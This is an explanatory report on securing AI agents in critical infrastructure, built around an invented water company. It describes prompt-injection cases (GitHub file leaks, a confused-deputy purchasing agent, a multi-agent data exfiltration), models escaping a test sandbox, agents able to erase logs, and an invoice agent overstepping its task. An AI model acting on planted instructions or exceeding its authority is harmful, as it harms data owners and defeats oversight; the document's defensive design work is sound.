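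Memory can carry the same text into a later session. An agent might read a stranger's email on Monday, save a summary, and retrieve it on Thursday as one of its own notes. Unless the note keeps the email's label, nobody can tell by then that a stranger influenced it. Doshi and colleagues apply a similar rule to privacy, requiring anything derived from private information to be at least as restricted as the original.

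When an agent calls a tool, the tool may receive only the agent's credentials, with no record of who prompted the request. Broad permissions make this worse, as with an email assistant that can write to any inbox in the organisation. Harm can also come from a combination of permitted actions. In a case on the code-sharing site GitHub, an agent's ordinary work included reading files and publishing text, and planted instructions led it to read private files and publish their contents.

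An agent can leak private information without an attacker. Doshi and colleagues describe a calendar agent whose user books a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and, in its email to colleagues, reveals what the appointment is for. A map of each tool on its own would not show this leak, because it comes from the path between the calendar and the outgoing email.

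A tool's replies and its description can both carry instructions to the model. The Australian directorate and its partners warn that agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, and that attackers publish malicious tools under names similar to those of legitimate ones.

A trustworthy tool can also mislead an agent by returning nothing. Song (2026) proposes in *Agentic Behavior Engineering* that every required piece of evidence arrive with a status: found, searched for but absent, lookup failed, or out of date. If a piece is missing, the agent should withhold its conclusion or refer the decision to a person, and say what is missing. With the broken email connector described earlier, the agent would receive "lookup failed" instead of an empty result that it could mistake for a day without complaints.

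When one agent sends another a request, it can be unclear whose authority is behind it. If one agent fully trusts another, anyone who takes over the second can mislead the first. An attacker can also impersonate an agent by stealing its access key, which is easier when several agents share one key or nobody ever changes it. Song recommends writing a contract for each handoff where responsibility, evidence or permissions change, and checking authority again at every delegation. The contract should require the sending agent to separate known facts from guesses. Otherwise, a guess that a sensor is faulty could reach a third agent as a confirmed fault.

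Agents that never exchange messages can also affect each other through shared internal services, such as the login system, file storage, logs and the password store. For example, one agent may write to a folder that another reads. Logs need particular care, because an agent that can edit them can remove the evidence of its own mistakes. The Australian directorate and its partners advise keeping agents in areas where they can't write to logs.

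### Levels, zones and one-way links

Plant engineers were drawing boundaries between networks long before language models existed, and three of their methods are useful here.

The Purdue Model arranges a plant's equipment by distance from the physical process. Level 0 holds the sensors, pumps and valves. Level 1 holds the controllers that run them, and level 2 holds the screens operators use to supervise a single process. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the historian, a database of past readings. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. CISA's December 2025 principles on AI in OT place predictive models mostly at levels 0 to 3 and language models at levels 4 and 5. The water company's agent belongs at level 4, three levels above the dosing controller.

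IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial security, instead groups equipment into zones by security needs and calls a controlled path between two zones a conduit. The NCSC's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, written with agencies from six other countries or their partners, recommends this method for drawing trust boundaries. It can separate systems that the Purdue Model puts at the same level. Reading customer email and ordering chemicals both happen at level 4, so a map based only on levels would show no boundary between them. They need separate zones because strangers can write to the email system and the ordering system spends the company's money.

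One-way links, such as the data diodes described earlier, protect the plant from commands sent back over the same link, but if a sensor is wrong, they still deliver the wrong reading. The sender also gets no confirmation that its data arrived, so the receiving side needs its own way to detect missing data.

### What the agencies advise about plant data

In the December principles, CISA and its partners advise operators to send out only the measurements or summaries the AI system needs. Plant data going to the business network should travel one way and pass through an audited staging buffer, a holding area where the operator can check and record what leaves. Any new connection into the plant, such as remote access for an AI vendor, should go through entry points the operator already controls.

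Sending data out creates a confidentiality risk even if nothing can come back. Network diagrams and control logic stay useful to an attacker for years. Flow and pressure readings normally lose their value sooner, but a model trained on them may retain traces for much longer. The water company should find out whether its model provider trains on telemetry and in which country it stores that data.

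CISA and its partners also point out that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. A utility could open a network path out of its plant by replacing a controller. The agencies recommend asking vendors where the models run, whether the device works without a connection, and whether the operator can switch the AI features off.

CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), published in April with four other US departments and agencies, covers plant security in general and adds a harsher assumption, that an attacker is already inside. Under zero trust, defenders act on that assumption, and no user or device gets access merely because of its place in the network. Operators then have to treat network separation as a policy and keep testing it, because someone can bridge an air gap with a USB stick, misconfigure a virtual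 network, or forget to remove a firewall exception.

In the April guide, CISA and its partners tell operators not to connect the office and plant identity systems directly. Hackers in the Volt Typhoon campaign, which US agencies attribute to China, have stolen credentials from the directory systems that manage office accounts. If the office and the plant share accounts, or if one system accepts the other's logins, an intruder can use those credentials to enter the plant without defeating the firewall. The guide also recommends that remote users enter only through a jump host, a hardened and closely monitored computer between the networks.

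The guide also describes boundaries inside the plant. Besides keeping safety systems separate, operators can set read and write permissions for individual values in a controller. A program could then read the chlorine level but not change the target dose. Old equipment often can't enforce permissions this specific, so operators may have to put the checks in front of it. They also need emergency access that still works when the normal login system doesn't, because locking operators out during a failure can cause harm.

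### The water company's map

The company's map, like its figures, is invented. The table lists the parts that matter most for safety.

| Part | Who can write to it | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Customer inbox | Anyone with an email address | The model's context and replies to customers |
| Agent's memory | The agent, after reading any source | Every later session |
| Copy of plant telemetry | The plant's export server | Summaries and dosing proposals |
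| Stock and supplier records | Purchasing staff and suppliers | Chemical orders |
| Ordering tool | The agent | Deliveries to both works |
| Dosing proposals | The agent | What operators read before changing a dose |
| Dosing controller | Operators and plant engineers | The chlorine pumps |

One of the two worst crossings is entirely inside the office. The agent that reads customer email, including messages from strangers, can also order chemicals. An attacker who got the model to obey a message could cancel a delivery or order the wrong product without needing a password.

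The company can remove this crossing by giving the two jobs to separate agents. The email agent has no ordering tool, and the ordering agent can read stock levels and approved suppliers but not customer email. Supplier messages need their own channel, because anyone can send an email that claims to come from a supplier.

The company can keep the link between complaints and dosing if it passes on counts instead of text. The email agent might report 14 taste complaints from the northern district on Tuesday, using a fixed list of districts and complaint types. A stranger could still send false complaints or trick the agent into miscounting, but could not pass a written instruction through the report. Because the public can influence the count, the company should use it to decide when to test the water, not how to change the dose.

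The other dangerous crossing leads from the office to the dosing controller. The NCSC wants every connection to start from inside the plant. An outside system that needs access should connect to a gateway that sits in a separate buffer network, often called a demilitarised zone, and relays the exchange. The agent could leave its proposals on a server in that network for a plant computer to collect.

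That arrangement keeps attackers from opening a connection into the plant, but it doesn't stop a bad proposal. Even when a plant computer opens the connection to collect a file, the file can contain a dangerous dose. The map therefore has to record which side can influence the other as well as which side opens the connection.

If the agent makes only four proposals a day, the company can take a simpler approach and have an operator read each one on an office screen, compare it with the plant's own instruments, and enter the new dose at the plant. Retyping one number takes less than a minute and removes the need for any network path into the plant. The operator then becomes the conduit, so safety depends on that person noticing a wrong number. It also depends on where the operator enters the dose, because if staff can open the dosing screen remotely from the same office computer, there is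 still a network path into the plant.

### Paths nobody drew

Staff draw the connections they know about, which may be only 20 or 30 of the 132 possible one-way connections on a map with 12 parts. An agent can also affect parts of the system it isn't directly connected to. If it can write to a file, and a program that reads the file can change a dose, the agent can change the dose.

Suppose the water company's agent saves a weekly dosing summary to a shared drive. Years earlier, an engineer built a spreadsheet that imports target doses from the same drive and loads them into the plant. Nobody thought of the spreadsheet as a system, so it was left off the map. The company has separated dosing proposals from the controller, but the agent's summary can bypass that boundary through the spreadsheet.

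Delegated access creates similar paths. An operations manager might connect the agent to a personal work account so it can arrange deliveries around the manager's calendar. If that account also opens the plant's remote-access gateway, the agent may now have a route into the plant that isn't in any design document. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners add that agents can start sub-agents and pass work along chains that operators can't always see.

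Maps can omit physical connections too. The NCSC cites an unsecured radio link inside a plant, which is part of the network's edge even if no diagram shows it. An owner can also be wrong about a boundary that is on the map, as OpenAI was about its test environment in July.

Network monitoring can reveal some of these paths. CISA and its partners recommend watching the points where the plant's network connects to others, since heavy traffic into the plant may indicate poor separation. They prefer passive monitoring because an active scan can knock old equipment offline. But monitoring shows only the connections that someone has used, so it might miss a forgotten account with access to the plant until an attacker logs in.

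Maps also go out of date. Song argues that most changes to an agent's behaviour start outside the team that runs it, for instance when a provider retires a model or another department changes a database. The water company would need to check its map after changes like these as well as after its own updates.

### Looking for missing paths with STPA

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method that looks for harm caused by the way parts interact. The Australian directorate and its partners recommend STPA and a version of it designed for security for use with agents. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) explains why older methods can miss such harm. A fault tree, for example, traces an accident back to parts that failed, but in the GitHub case the file reader and the publishing tool both worked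 correctly.

An STPA team starts with the losses it wants to prevent, such as illness among customers. It then identifies hazards, the system states that could lead to those losses, such as water leaving the works with too little chlorine. Next it draws the system as a hierarchy of controllers. Each controller sends commands, called control actions, to the level below and receives feedback about what happened. At the water company, the operator controls the dosing controller, which controls the pump. The agent influences the operator through its proposals, so the team includes it in the drawing.

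The team then asks how each control action could become unsafe. STPA uses four categories, which the table applies to a proposal to change the chlorine dose.

| How the action becomes unsafe | Example at the water company | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gives it when it does harm | The agent proposes a lower dose while chlorine is already falling | The telemetry copy has stopped updating |
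| Nobody gives it when the system needs it | No proposal comes during a hot week, and operators wait for one | The agent has failed without an alarm |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | An operator applies the morning's proposal in the evening | The proposal has no expiry time |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | A temporary increase stays in force for a month | Nobody has the job of ending it |

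Finally, the team works out what could cause each unsafe action and writes a rule to prevent it. For example, a proposal might expire after two hours, or the agent might have to withhold it if any reading is more than ten minutes old. Neither rule requires the team to predict what a language model will write.

This process can uncover missing paths because it starts from the pump. Someone tracing the agent's output may stop at the shared drive. An STPA team asks what can change the target dose, and a plant engineer is likely to mention the operator's screen, the maintenance laptop and the old spreadsheet. The team can then trace the spreadsheet back to the agent. The method depends on that engineer taking part.

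Doshi and colleagues adapted the method to agents. They list everyone the agent affects, ask what each person values, and turn those values into possible losses. For the calendar agent, the user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. They then write requirements precise enough for software to check, such as a rule that no email may include details private to anyone but its recipient.

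They also built a formal model of the tools and data flows and used a program to search every sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, the program quickly found private data reaching an outside email. With them, it found no violations, and the agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. The search can find routes that a person would overlook, but it only covers tools in the model, so it would miss the spreadsheet if nobody had entered it. The researchers had not yet tested their rules on a running agent.

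STPA also leaves much to judgement. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would plausibly draw different control structures and find different hazards from the same material. They regard this as normal for such methods, which are meant to make the judgements open to review. The water company could have two teams analyse the dosing system separately and compare results, but that would be hard to justify for the email agent once its other tasks have been removed.

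A company short of safety engineers might use a language model for the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to such tools and identifies hazards in them. Someone could tamper with the system description to steer the analysis, or the tool could email its report before anyone has resolved the errors in it. The water company would have to add such a tool to its map and label everyone who can write to the documents it reads.

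## Enforcing the boundaries outside the model

Every crossing on the water company's map needs a check, and the company can't leave those checks to the model. If a stranger's email leads the model to request a harmful action, the same email can lead it to judge the action acceptable. Security engineers therefore let the model propose an action and have a separate component decide whether it goes ahead.

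That component is a policy decision point, which is software outside the AI model that uses fixed rules to allow, refuse or hold each requested action. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend a central one that rechecks identity and authorisation for every request.

### One order from start to finish

Suppose the company has split its agent as described earlier. The ordering agent finds that a works has only nine days' supply of sodium hypochlorite, a liquid source of chlorine, and the model writes a request to buy 12 tonnes. (The figures in this example are invented.) No order has been placed yet, because a model can only produce text.

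The request passes through the harness, the ordinary software that connects a model to its instructions and tools, and reaches a gateway. The gateway adds facts that the model has no way to write: which agent is running, which task it is working on, and who started that task. It then sends everything to the policy decision point, which applies one rule:

> Allow the call only if the agent's identity is valid, the tool is on the list for its task, the arguments are within their limits, the data may go to that destination, and any required approval is present.

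| Condition | Check on the chlorine order | A request that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The key belongs to the ordering agent, and the company's register lists that agent | A program using a retired agent's key |
| Tool | The task "restock chemicals" includes the ordering tool | The same agent trying to send email |
| Arguments | An approved product, and no more than 15 tonnes | 150 tonnes, or a product not on the list |
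| Destination | The order details go to an approved supplier | The order details go to an unknown web address |
| Approval | None needed below £5,000 | A £9,000 order that no manager has approved |

All five conditions must hold, so an order from a valid agent for a sensible quantity still fails if the destination is wrong. If only the approval is missing, the decision point holds the order until a manager responds. The facts behind each check must also come from outside the model. If the agent could fill in a field marked "approved by manager", the last condition would test only the model's own output.

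Once the decision point allows the order, a credential service issues a key that works only for this supplier's ordering system and expires after a few minutes. The gateway uses the key without exposing it to the model. The ordering system applies its own spending limit before accepting the order, and the gateway records the request, the decision and the result. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends placing controls like that spending limit as close as possible to the effect they restrict. The limit would still apply if the agent reached the ordering system without going through the gateway.

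Limits on suppliers and amounts can't catch everything. OpenAI describes an agent that processes invoices and notices that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse. The agent tries to renew it to keep the invoice work going. The supplier and price may be acceptable, but renewing means entering a contract, and nobody gave the agent that job. A fixed rule stops the renewal only if someone has defined the task narrowly enough, for example by allowing payments only against an invoice that matches a purchase order. Writing these definitions is probably the hardest part of the design, because people have to say in advance what a job does not include.

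The company also has to plan for the decision point failing. In a worked example about an agent that approves product reviews, Song has the gateway fail closed, so reviews wait in a queue whenever the policy service is unavailable. The water company can do the same with this chemical order, since the works has nine days' supply and can wait a day or two for the service to return. More urgent actions would need a backup decision point or a manual route around it.

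### The controls that support the decision

A policy decision point achieves little if the agent can act without going through it. Several older security controls close off the other routes.

Each agent needs its own identity. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise giving every agent its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a trusted registry, and refusing any unregistered agent or key. Operators should regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running. An agent's identity should also be separate from any employee's. If the ordering agent logs in as the purchasing manager, it can do everything the manager can, and nobody can tell afterwards which of them placed an order.

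Credentials should expire with the task. In OpenAI's design, starting a task creates a token that records the task's purpose, its limits and who requested it. The agent's software exchanges this token for narrower credentials, each for one resource and one action. Anyone who steals one of these credentials gets brief access to a single system. Credentials should also be kept away from the model, because it can repeat anything in its context.

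Checking authorisation at every call accounts for changes that happen after a task begins, such as an employee leaving or a manager withdrawing a supplier's approval. An update may also let a connector write data, though it could only read data when the company approved it. OpenAI advises blocking new functions like this until their owner has reviewed them.

The agent should run in an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses it can reach. A harness doesn't necessarily provide this isolation. Outbound limits matter even for an agent that can only read, because an agent allowed to analyse customer records could still send the results somewhere it shouldn't. An agent with a command line and unrestricted internet access could bypass most of the checks above it. The ordering agent needs to reach only the stock system and a few suppliers, so a firewall can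 block every other address. The company should test that block from inside the environment, because models got out of a supposedly closed test environment in July.

The gateway should write the logs, and the agent should not be able to change them. At a minimum, OpenAI would record who started the task, which agent acted, the tool and destination, any approval, the decision, and what changed as a result. Investigators can then tell a harmful attempt that the controls blocked from one that succeeded.

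### How a purchasing agent becomes a confused deputy

The joint guidance's purchasing scenario shows what can happen without these controls. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to reduce friction and reviews that access only once, when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent's output. When an attacker takes over a minor tool, they inherit the agent's access.

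The attacker turns the agent into a confused deputy, using carefully written requests to get it to change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do. No alert goes off, because each action comes from a trusted agent with valid permissions, and the logs look legitimate.

The organisation made two mistakes that reinforced each other. It gave the agent broad access, which was worth an attacker's effort to take, and it relied on an old permission, so no system checked again whether the agent should have that access. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call the result of such one-time checks a stale "allow" decision.

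A decision point has to check where a request came from as well as whether the purchasing agent may approve payments. If it checks only the agent's permission, every request will pass, including those that began with an attacker, no matter how often it checks. A scheduling tool has no authority to approve payments, so a payment that starts with text from that tool should fail even though the agent can normally pay.

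That is difficult to enforce, because nobody can reliably tell which text in a model's context led to a particular request. Meta and Google DeepMind have each published a workaround. Meta's restricts the powers an agent can combine in one session, and DeepMind's tracks the origin of each piece of data.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a design rule for limiting the damage from prompt injection. It concerns three properties:

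- The agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- The agent has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- The agent can change the state of a system or communicate externally.

Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in a session: exposure to potentially hostile text, access to something valuable, and the ability to cause external effects. The most serious attacks need all three.

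Meta's main example is an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to collect private mail and forward it to the attacker. The developer can prevent this by letting the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, by running it in a test environment with no real data, or by letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft.

When a job needs all three properties, the developer can divide it into sessions that each start with an empty context. If the job has to happen in one session, Meta says the agent must not operate autonomously and needs supervision, at a minimum through human approval or another reliable form of validation. An agent can sometimes change configuration partway through a session. For example, it can search the internet first, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

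The water company's original agent had all three properties. Splitting it helped only partly, because the new email agent still reads messages from strangers, looks up customer accounts and sends replies. The company could fix this by having ordinary software limit each session to one customer's account and send the reply only to the address already on file. A malicious message could still produce a wrong or rude answer, but any private details in it would go to the person they belong to.

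The rule depends heavily on what counts as a session. An agent that starts a new session by loading its saved notes on a stranger's email brings in untrustworthy input, so the company would have to count those notes under the first property. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user may confirm a warning without thinking. The ordering agent satisfies the rule because it reads nothing from the public, but it could still order the wrong chemical.

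### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which lets an agent combine all three of Meta's properties but controls how data moves between them.

CaMeL builds on a two-model design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model reads the user's request, plans the work and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains a flaw that the DeepMind researchers found in it. For example, a user asks an agent to send Bob a document that Bob requested at a meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. Someone who tampers with the notes can't add a step to the plan but can change the address.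 The agent then follows the correct plan and sends the document to the attacker.

CaMeL addresses both kinds of attack in four steps:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, written in a restricted form of the Python language, before the agent reads any untrusted data.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the program and calls the tools. When it needs a fact from untrusted text, it asks the quarantined model to return a value in a set format, such as an email address.
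3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may read it. Anything it calculates from that value gets the same restrictions.
4. Before a tool call, the interpreter applies a security policy to the labels and allows or refuses the call.

In Bob's case, the label shows that the address came from the meeting notes. If the policy requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter can refuse to send the document or ask the user first. The interpreter is therefore a policy decision point that has a record of where each argument came from. The purchasing scenario lacks that information.

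Someone has to write the policies for this protection and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, is nervous about any system that expects ordinary users to do that. The planning model must also write code to handle tool replies before it sees any, so developers have to document the format of each tool's replies in detail.

CaMeL suits tasks whose steps are clear from the start. The water company could ask it to find today's reports of burst pipes and pass the addresses to the repair crew. An instruction to read a complaint and do whatever it requires is much harder, because the plan would depend on text that the planner isn't allowed to read.

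### How many tasks CaMeL completes

Researchers usually evaluate CaMeL on AgentDojo, which has 97 ordinary office, messaging, banking and travel tasks for agents, and 35 attack goals. Testers pursue the attack goals by planting instructions in the data the agent reads, then count how many tasks the agent completes and how often the attacks succeed.

*AutoDojo* (2026) compared several models with and without CaMeL on three of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack and the success rate of a standard set of attacks.

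| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks successful, no defence | Attacks successful, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 26.3% | 58.6% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 28.1% | 50.4% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 77.2% | 52.6% | 6.9% | 1.8% |

CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks, but two of the three models completed fewer than half as many tasks with it as without it. In a separate test on the full set, *SecureClaw* (2026) reported that none of 629 attacks against CaMeL succeeded, but that it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks.

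An agent that did nothing would have a perfect security score, so security and task completion have to be considered together. *MetaPermit* (2026) examined CaMeL's runs with the model MiniMax-M2.7 and found that the agent usually retrieved the necessary information but stopped before finishing the user's task. Those runs counted as successful defences. CaMeL needs the model to write a program that its interpreter can run, and some models do this more reliably than others.

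CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for stronger models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) applied CaMeL to teams of agents doing professional tasks from the AssetOpsBench test. The share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

They ran CaMeL without any security policies, so these figures show only the effect of planning before reading. The policies can reduce completion much more. When Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks in *The LLMbda Calculus*, turning the policies on roughly halved completion, to 18 of 48 runs. CaMeL also needs more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output for the median task, using GPT-4o.

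### The designs that followed in 2026

Protecting each agent separately leaves a gap when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team in which one agent read job applications from a database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. CaMeL protected all three. The coordinator passed on a summary containing a hidden instruction, and the third agent received it as part of its orders and sent the applicants' data to an outside address. Each agent had followed its own plan correctly, but data that the first two treated as untrusted had become a trusted instruction for the third.

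Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. On AssetOpsBench, the extra protection reduced task completion by a further 3.2 points on average. The water company's plan to send complaint counts instead of complaint text is a simpler form of the same idea.

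Garby and colleagues found subtler leaks that CaMeL's labels miss. Suppose a program sets a flag to "rich" and clears it only if an account balance is low. When the balance is high, the program skips that step and CaMeL never marks the flag as secret, even though anyone who sees it learns something about the balance. The researchers designed a small programming language whose labels also account for skipped steps, and verified its security guarantees with the proof checker Lean.

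The RANDORI agent completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its policies on. It was attacked in 1,296 runs and resisted in all but two. These results come partly from endorsement, an explicit step in the plan that accepts a piece of untrusted data for a particular use. Auditors can find and question each endorsement.

The team's breakdown of the attacks gives reason for caution about headline success rates. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool or file that the plan would never have included, so planning in advance was generally enough to defeat them. Both of RANDORI's failures came from one of the other 47 combinations. The user had told the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. Data labels can show that the request came from a file,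 but not that it is fraudulent.

Two other designs check an agent's program before it runs. In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) have the agent write in the language Scala, whose compiler rejects code that could send classified data somewhere unauthorised. They found no significant loss in task performance.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL by checking the whole plan before it runs. In one example, an agent may disconnect a computer from the network only after the incident response team approves. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when it reached that step, perhaps after a long and expensive analysis. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a diagram of every possible path and searches it for violations. If it finds one, it sends the offending path back to the planning model for repair. The method simplifies loops,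 so it may reject some safe plans.

*SecureClaw* keeps the usual cycle in which an agent acts, sees the result and decides what to do next. It completed 59 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL in the same comparison, although CaMeL had the lowest attack success rate. The studies used different models, tasks and attacks, so their results don't support a ranking of all these systems. They suggest that much of CaMeL's early loss in performance came from its design and the models available, and that enforcement outside the model doesn't have to reduce performance so much.

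### Simple guards and trained behaviour

Safety engineers have long put simple, reliable components around complex ones they can't fully trust. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) applies this practice to AI. A guard component monitors the complex system and intervenes if that system leaves a safe range. Engineers can then make a strong case for the safety of the whole system while assuming little about the AI inside it.

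A guard on the water company's dosing controller might reject any target outside 0.5 to 1.5 milligrams of chlorine per litre, or any change of more than 0.3 in a day (invented figures). Engineers can test the rule at each limit and understand all of its code. They don't need to know why a proposal was wrong, or whether it came from a faulty model, an attacker or a tired operator.

The alternative is to make the model itself behave well through training, built-in safeguards and testing. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that this can provide enough assurance for critical systems. Engineers of conventional safety-critical computers typically aim for less than one failure in a billion demands, and testing alone can't establish a rate that low. They also need a near-complete understanding of how the system works, which nobody has for a large trained model.

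The case for training as a defense is stronger with recent models than it was with older ones. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks in the multi-agent AgentDojo tests even without CaMeL. If training can achieve that, a company might reasonably ask why it should pay for other defenses.

But even with 949 successful defenses, the true attack success rate could be as high as 0.4%, the upper end of the researchers' 95% confidence interval. At that rate, if each attempt were independent, someone who sent 1,000 malicious emails would have about a 98% chance of getting at least one through. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that in a large-scale test, attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model. Multi-CaMeL's perfect score has the same statistical limit, but its design gives a separate reason to expect new attacks of the same kind to fail.

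Training still covers things that a simple guard can't. The chlorine guard would accept both 0.8 and 1.2 milligrams per litre, although only one might be right for a hot week with ageing pipes. A well-trained model is more likely to choose correctly within the permitted range. It might also flag a suspicious payment request that no rule about data sources would catch.

Guards work less well when judging an action takes as much understanding as choosing it. A guard that stops a self-driving car from hitting another vehicle has to recognise the vehicle, which usually requires machine learning, so the guard can make the same kinds of mistake as the system it is supposed to limit. The water company has a similar problem with email. To decide whether a reply gives a household dangerous advice about its water, a checker would need to understand the customer's question, the language of the reply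 and some chemistry.

Bloomfield and Rushby suggest layers of guards for these cases. The first guard might use machine learning, with simpler or differently built guards around it and conventional software on the outside. The layers should differ enough that one mistake doesn't defeat them all. OpenAI likewise accepts that a second model can review an action and recommend escalation, but says this advice should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

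Designers can sometimes change the action so that a simple guard can judge it. The water company could have its chemists write, say, 40 answers to common water safety questions and let the email agent choose among them. The guard would then only have to check that the reply matches an approved answer. The agent could still choose the wrong answer, but it couldn't invent dangerous advice. Customers with unusual questions would have to wait for staff to reply.

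## Choosing which actions need a person's approval

A policy decision point can hold an action until a person approves it, but someone has to choose which actions it holds. If the water company held every action, its staff would have to approve about 300 customer replies a day, and a dangerous chlorine dose could sit in the same queue as a reply about a late bill. If it held too few, the dangerous dose could go through without anyone checking it.

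### Before, during, after or not at all

Human control points can come before, during or after an action, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want developers to build all three kinds into an agent's workflow. Some actions need no human involvement when they happen, as long as people have set the limits in advance.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes four ways of combining AI with human oversight in critical infrastructure. The paper mainly covers robots and other machines, but the four modes suit software agents too. With a human in the loop, the action waits for a person's approval. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a supervisor watches and can take over.

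In a fully automated system, nobody takes part in routine decisions. Sharma and Pursiainen give the example of a power grid that must balance its load within milliseconds, which is too fast for people. They accept full automation there only if engineers have made the system safe by design. The fourth mode, human in command, puts people in charge of goals, safety limits and the thresholds for escalating a problem. It suits large failures and crises, where someone has to make political or ethical choices that no past data can settle.

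None of the four modes covers review after the event, so the table adds it.

| When a person acts | Oversight mode | Suitable actions | Example at the water company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before each action | Human in the loop | Serious consequences, and time to wait | Changing a chlorine dose |
| During the action | Human on the loop | Steady work that someone can interrupt in time | A robot inspecting a water main |
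| After the action | None of the four | Frequent, reversible actions that do little harm | Correcting a stock record |
| Never, within set limits | Fully automated | Low risk, or too fast for people | The controller's second-by-second pump adjustments |
| In advance, by setting goals and limits | Human in command | Crises and hard trade-offs | Deciding which districts get water if both works fail |

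Watching an action is useful only if it lasts long enough to interrupt. A robot takes hours to inspect a main, but an agent places a chemical order in about a second, so a person can realistically check the order only before or after it goes out. Reviewing it afterwards is useful only if somebody can still reverse it.

One company will need several modes at once. For water systems, Sharma and Pursiainen recommend that a person supervise routine inspection and approve any decision to intervene that affects safety or continuity of service.

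### Turning the agencies' test into a rule

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They want human approval for actions that have a high impact or are difficult to reverse, but they don't explain how to weigh the three factors against each other. One way is to compare the loss that approval would prevent with what approval costs. That takes five estimates:

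- p is the chance that the action is wrong.
- L is the loss from a wrong action that nobody can undo.
- d is the chance that the reviewer catches the error.
- c is the cost of the reviewer's time.
- w is the cost of waiting for the reviewer.

Without approval, the company expects to lose p × L on each action. With approval, it still loses p × L × (1 − d) through the errors the reviewer misses, and it also pays c + w. Approval is therefore worth its cost when

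> p × L × d > c + w

In the rule, p is the likelihood, and L reflects both impact and reversibility because it excludes any loss that the company can fully reverse. The table applies the rule to the water company, and all its figures are invented.

| Action | p | L | d | Loss prevented (p × L × d) | Cost of approval (c + w) | Approval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine dosing change | 0.5% | $2,000,000 | 0.7 | $7,000 | $50 | Yes |
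| Customer reply | 2% | $20 | 0.7 | $0.28 | $3 | No |
| Chemical order of $500 | 1% | $500 | 0.7 | $3.50 | $5 | No |
| Chemical order of $50,000 | 1% | $50,000 | 0.7 | $350 | $5 | Yes |

Reviewing all 300 replies would cost $900 a day and prevent about $84 of harm. For the chemical orders, L is the full price, assuming the supplier accepts no returns and checks at the gate keep a wrong chemical out of the works. This puts the break-even order at about $714. The £5,000 limit in the earlier ordering example would make sense only if the company could recover most of the price of a mistaken order.

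The rule also explains why the grid operator can't require a person's approval for load balancing. A correction is worthless after a few seconds, so w is very large.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a different rule. An agent should escalate to a person if its chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a spending limit. Any one of these is enough, so a low chance of error can't cancel out a very large loss, as it can when the two are multiplied. But the guide counts sending an email as irreversible, so someone at the water company would have to approve every customer reply, even though a mistaken one usually does about $20 of harm. Multiplying the chance of error by the loss works better for everyday actions like this.

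### Small actions that add up

A hundred chemical orders of $500 come to $50,000. Under the rule, a manager would review a single order for that amount but none of the hundred small ones. Reviewing the small orders one by one still isn't worthwhile, since it would cost $500 and prevent $350 of loss. The mistake is treating them as a hundred separate decisions. If one faulty stock reading caused all the orders, a manager could review the whole batch once, for about $5, and have the same 70% chance of catching the problem.

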